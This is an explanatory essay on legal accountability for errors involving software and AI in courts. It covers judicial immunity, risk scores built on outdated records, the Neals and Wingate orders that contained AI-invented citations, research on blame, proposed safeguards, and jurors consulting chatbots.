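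Judicial discipline concerns a judge's conduct, whatever the result of the case. American federal courts dismiss disciplinary complaints that only dispute a ruling, and only Congress can remove a federal judge from office. But carelessness can still be misconduct. In the ABA Journal article *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the legal ethics professor Bruce Green argues that judges can face sanctions for the same kinds of errors as lawyers, because ethics rules require judges to work competently and diligently. Such rules are based on the assumption that the judge did the work or supervised whoever did.

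Suing the judge almost never succeeds. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed no lawyer for the girl, who thought she was having her appendix out. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) that she could not sue the judge. The usual justification for this immunity is that judges who feared lawsuits would decide timidly, and that appeals will correct their mistakes.

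American prosecutors have the same immunity when they bring charges and present a case, though less when they investigate or advise the police. In *Van de Kamp v. Goldstein* (2009), the Supreme Court extended this immunity to supervisors who had not set up a system for sharing information about deals with informers. Thomas Goldstein had spent 24 years in prison after an informer testified against him. A chief prosecutor who chose a bad program for organising evidence might claim the same protection.

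Compensation schemes for wrongful convictions usually don't require claimants to show who was at fault, which should suit mistakes that involve software. But they require strong proof of innocence. Under American federal law, people who prove that they did not commit the crime can receive up to $50,000 for each year in prison, or $100,000 for each year on death row. In England, a new fact must show beyond reasonable doubt that the claimant did not commit the crime. Neither scheme covers someone who spends months in jail awaiting trial and is then acquitted.

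### An old shoplifting charge

Suppose prosecutors dropped the robbery suspect's shoplifting charge in January, but a state database still lists it as pending when police arrest him in June. Court staff copy the entry into the Public Safety Assessment. The entry raises his score and adds a violence flag, which in New Orleans means a detention hearing. The judge detains him, and he spends six weeks in jail before his lawyer obtains papers showing the dismissal.

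The agency that runs the database could have known about the dismissal, because the court in the shoplifting case had recorded it. Federal regulations give most state record agencies 90 days to add the outcome of a case, and let people inspect and challenge their own records. The man can therefore get the entry corrected, but a claim for damages would face the state's immunity from suit.

Courts have also been lenient about outdated records. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), Alabama police arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn five months earlier but never removed from its computer system. They found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use this evidence because the mistake was merely negligent, though it suggested that reckless record-keeping might be different.

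The software vendor could not have known that this particular charge was out of date, but it could have known that such databases lag and could have designed the program to show when someone last checked each entry. Its duties come mainly from its contract with the court, which the defendant did not sign.

Suing the developers as makers of a defective product may not work either. June Rodgers tried this after a man was accused of murdering her son. A New Jersey court had used the PSA in deciding to release him. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the PSA was not a "product" under the state's liability law. Someone wrongly detained with the help of the PSA would probably face the same obstacle in New Jersey, although other states define products differently.

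Court administrators were in the best position to prevent the error, because they decide whether staff must confirm a pending charge with the court that is supposed to be hearing it. The defence lawyer can ask staff to correct the entry and recalculate the score the same day. The defendant is less likely to win damages. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the Supreme Court refused full immunity to a court reporter because producing a transcript did not involve the kind of discretion a judge exercises, and copying a database entry arguably does not either. But federal civil-rights claims generally require more than carelessness, so a claim over a copying error might fail even without immunity.

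If the prosecutor's own office dropped the charge, she could have found the dismissal in its files. She must not present facts she knows to be false, but she is immune from damages if she honestly repeats the mistake at the hearing.

The judge could have asked the man whether the shoplifting case was still open. If her reasons mention a pending charge, his lawyer can spot the mistake and ask her to reopen the hearing, but if they mention only a high score, the lawyer first has to find out what went into the score. Either way, the man can seek his release but cannot recover damages from her.

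A paper file could have contained the same mistake. A judge reading "shoplifting" might have thought it trivial, whereas the software turned it into three points, which helped trigger a warning about violence. The simplest precaution is to show the man the facts behind his score before anyone decides, since he is probably the only person involved who knows the charge no longer stands. That would not have worked in the Utah trial, where judges made their first decision without hearing from the defendant.

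### Two judges whose staff used AI

The best-documented errors by judges themselves come from two American civil cases. On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss investors' claim against the drug company CorMedix. About three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to him about mistakes in his opinion. In a letter to the judge, Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) listed quotations that the defendants denied making, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and cases whose outcomes the opinion misstated. The company's lawyers had not mentioned AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals withdrew the opinion and in late August filed a corrected one that reached the same result.

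The errors in Mississippi were worse. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Jackson, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. An appeal court later found that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and cited declarations from four people who "may not even exist" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). The state's lawyers pointed out errors in the order two days after it was issued. Wingate replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date and still cited a case that does not exist. He refused to put the first version back on the public docket and called the inaccuracies "clerical".

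Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges in October whether AI was involved. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without disclosing it. His chambers already banned this, but he had told his staff only by word of mouth. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both wrote that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual checks, which Neals called "human error" and Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight".

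The two letters, written a day apart, share several sentences almost word for word, so their agreement does little to corroborate either account. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before the court issued it. Each judge either read it and missed serious errors, or did not check an order issued in his name. Neals called the episode "unforeseeable", although he had anticipated it in his own ban.

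Each judge wrote that he had dealt with his staff member's conduct, and Wingate accepted that verifying every cited case was his job. Neals put his ban in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft, with a printout of every cited case attached.

In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Mississippi, cancelled an injunction that Judge Wingate had issued after the faulty order and moved the case to another judge. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Extracts in The Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) show that the majority objected that he had cut the invented facts from the order without explaining why it should stand without them. The majority also thought that he had misread the law, so the ruling doesn't show that AI errors alone would get a judge removed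 from a case.

*5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one of the appeal judges at the August hearing asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. Nobody can answer that from the text of a decision alone. Neals reached the same result after removing the errors, which may mean that they never mattered, or that he was reluctant to change his mind.

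Courts have penalized lawyers more directly for similar mistakes. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course for invented quotations in a brief, according to The Straits Times.

Courts have confirmed other cases since. In October 2025 an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a robbery conviction because the judge had left in his judgment a chatbot's message saying that a section was ready to copy and paste. In June 2026 a Georgia appeal court cancelled part of a ruling in a discrimination case that relied on at least one invented decision. The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the order and the judge had signed it, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*. The appeal judges called the lawyer's conduct "troubling" and the judge's failure to notice "regrettable". An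 Oklahoma judge has also admitted issuing fictitious citations, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026).

A New York bill from November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority", which means statutes and cases that do not exist, according to the Queens Daily Eagle. The state's judicial conduct commission would consider how much the judge was to blame and whether the error affected the outcome. The bill would cover the nonexistent case in Wingate's order but apparently not the invented plaintiffs, and it would not apply to a judge who relied on a wrong risk score.

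### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared some human operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and the system keeps its reputation. One of her examples is the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, suddenly leaving the pilots to fly by hand. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that accounts of the crash paid too little attention to how automation had put them in that position.

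Experiments give her some support. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in cars that a person and a program controlled together. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the driver more. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha asked about bail decisions. People blamed a program and a human about equally for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions, but assigned the human more responsibility for putting things right.

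Courts can create the same problem by giving someone a tool she cannot check. In *AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings*, Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna (2024) compare several tools from European justice systems and argue that a user can fairly answer for software she doesn't understand if she can check what came out against what went in. In many Italian courts, judges dictate the minutes of a hearing to a speech-to-text program while the lawyers watch the text on a second screen and correct it. The lawyers don't know how the program recognises words, but they can check the text because they heard what the witness said.

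Germany's Smart Sentencing project is harder to check. Judges upload their rulings, and the software classifies them so that other judges can look up past sentences. The judge who uploads a ruling is supposed to correct its classification. If she is busy and accepts it without checking, another judge may later rely on a misleading comparison without knowing who missed the mistake. Contini and colleagues suggest that groups of judges check the classifications together, which would help but would use up some of the time the software saves.

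They are most worried about tools such as RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia use to estimate whether inmates will be violent or reoffend. Its full version uses ordinary statistics, not machine learning, to assess 43 risk factors. Staff know the factors but not how the program weighs them. They can change a rating but must justify doing so, while accepting one requires no justification, and they change fewer than 5 percent of ratings. Inmates don't learn their risk level, so they cannot challenge it or work on the factors within their control.

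As with bail scores, a high rate of agreement does not prove that the tool makes the decisions, particularly since staff supply many of the answers behind the ratings. The figure also describes prison staff, not the judges who later rule on an inmate's release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges, mostly American ones, often override risk scores. The comparison suggests an easy reform, requiring staff to give a short reason for accepting a rating as well as for changing it. At present the form makes agreeing easier, and a staff member who had overruled a high rating would have the most to explain if the inmate were released and attacked someone.

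### Hiding behind the score

An official can also use a tool to shift blame. A judge who releases a man before trial risks public anger if he kills someone, but she seldom hears about the people she kept in jail who would have done no harm. She can cite a low risk score to defend a release, or use a high one to justify detaining someone she already wanted to detain.

The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed judges in four American courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) and found that the judges used pretrial scores selectively, sometimes as cover for decisions that might attract criticism. Judges may not want to admit this in an interview, so the practice could be more common than they said. Loomis's sentencing raised a similar suspicion, since the judge cited the score and later said it had made no difference.

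In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy used two survey experiments on representative American samples to test whether the public would blame a judge less for a bad outcome if she had followed an algorithm's recommendation, and more if she had rejected it. On average, they found neither effect, and the algorithm made no more difference than advice from other sources. However, people did blame the judge more when they thought she was avoiding her responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm.

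A study of medical liability had a different result. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to act as jurors in a case about a doctor who had injured a patient. Doctors who accepted a program's advice to provide standard treatment faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. Malpractice law gives jurors a professional standard for judging the doctor, but there is no equally clear standard for bail judges. A doctor or judge who believes that a program's advice protects her from blame has a reason to follow it, even if the public would not blame her for overruling it.

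### Which safeguard would catch which mistake?

Reformers have proposed disclosure, record-keeping, testing, access for the defence, and bans. The table compares the first four against the kinds of mistakes described above.

| Safeguard | Outdated record | Formula that misjudges one group | Invented case in a ruling | Official who follows the tool out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that AI was used | Only if the notice lists the facts entered | No | Perhaps, by prompting someone to check | No |
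| Logs of inputs and outputs | Yes, if someone looks | Only across many cases | Can show how it got in | Only if they include the official's own earlier view |
| Independent testing | Can show how common such errors are | Yes | Can show how often a product invents cases | Only in trials with real users |
| Access for the defence | Yes | Perhaps, with an expert | Adds little, since anyone can look up a case | No |

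A judge can disclose her staff's use of AI only if she knows about it. By Neals's account, his intern had hidden using ChatGPT, so he could not have disclosed it. The interim guidance for US federal courts only recommends that users consider whether to disclose AI use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

A log is useful only if it is kept. The Fifth Circuit considered itself lucky that the state's lawyers had attached a copy of Wingate's first order to a later motion, because Wingate had removed the order from public view. He wrote that leaving it on the docket would have confused people and that the clerk's office would keep a copy. He could have left it there with a clear note that it had been replaced. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months,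 but an appeal or a wrongful conviction claim may come years later.

To detect habitual deference, a log would have to record what the official thought before she saw the tool's output. Recording her view first may also improve the decision. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement. The participants were not judges, but courts could easily try having officials record their views first.

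Independent testing is the best way to find a formula that works badly for a whole group, a flaw that an individual defendant could hardly prove. But Contini and colleagues point out that a judge can't tell from a certificate based on thousands of cases whether the suggestion in front of her is right. To check the suggestion in his own case, the defendant needs access to his data, and sometimes to the formula.

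Several American states have limited trade secrecy for this reason. Since 2019 Idaho has required developers of pretrial risk tools to make their documentation public and barred them from withholding it as a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court let a murder defendant's experts examine the source code of a DNA program under a confidentiality order. Such an order protects the company from competitors while letting the defence look for faults, but it helps only defendants who can find and pay an expert.

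When courts buy the software, they can also put duties on the vendor. A contract could require the vendor to publish the software's error rates, warn every court when it discovers a fault, and pay for reviewing past cases that the fault might have changed. The vendor would then have a financial reason to find its own mistakes, which existing law seldom gives it.

A ban could prevent all four mistakes if everyone obeyed it, but Neals already had one. People who break a ban have a reason to hide it, so violations are hard to notice. Bans work better against official purchases, such as a scoring program that a court installs for every judge, than against a chatbot on an intern's phone. Having a second person open every cited decision is a more reliable way to catch invented cases than a ban, as long as nobody can publish the ruling without that check. Both judges already had a review process,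 but their drafts went out without it.

### After a jury's verdict

These safeguards are all hard to apply to juries. A jury gives no reasons for an appeal court to check, and no one can sue or discipline jurors for reaching the wrong verdict. Appeals therefore focus on what the judge did, such as which evidence she admitted and how she explained the law.

American and English law also restrict what anyone can find out about how a jury reached its verdict. Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) stops jurors from testifying about their discussions or their reasons for voting as they did. Exceptions include outside information, outside influence and clear racial bias. In England, disclosing what jurors said during deliberations is a crime, though jurors can report suspected misconduct to the authorities. These rules protect jurors from pressure and keep verdicts final.

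The US Supreme Court applied the federal rule strictly in *Tanner v. United States* (1987). After two men were convicted of fraud, jurors told the defence that other jurors had drunk heavily at lunch, used cocaine and slept through parts of the trial. The Court refused to let the jurors testify about this because it considered alcohol and drug use internal matters, like illness or lack of sleep.

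Suppose a juror reveals after a conviction that another juror described the trial to a chatbot and read its answer to the rest of the jury. An American judge could not ask whether the answer changed anyone's vote, so she would have to estimate its effect on a typical juror. That test suits a newspaper article, which every reader sees in the same form. It suits a chatbot's answer less well, because the answer responds to one juror's doubts and a typical juror might have asked something else.

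Now suppose the jurors saw only evidence the judge had admitted, including a DNA program's likelihood ratio, and half of them misunderstood the ratio. They could not testify about the misunderstanding, because no outside information had reached them. An appeal court could decide whether the judge should have excluded the ratio or explained it better. It would then have to guess whether the jury would have reached the same verdict on the other evidence.

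Software that the court supplies might count as either an external or an internal influence on the jury. If a translation program turned "I didn't see him" into "I saw him", a defendant could argue that it had brought false information into the jury room. A prosecutor could reply that *Tanner* treats a juror's failure to understand the evidence as internal.

In *Tanner* the Court thought other protections were adequate. Lawyers question jurors before the trial, the judge and court staff can watch them during it, and jurors can report one another before the verdict. A judge may notice a juror asleep in the jury box, but she won't see him typing questions into a phone at home. That leaves the other jurors, who need to know to report it at once, because before the verdict the judge can still question the juror, replace him or start the trial again.
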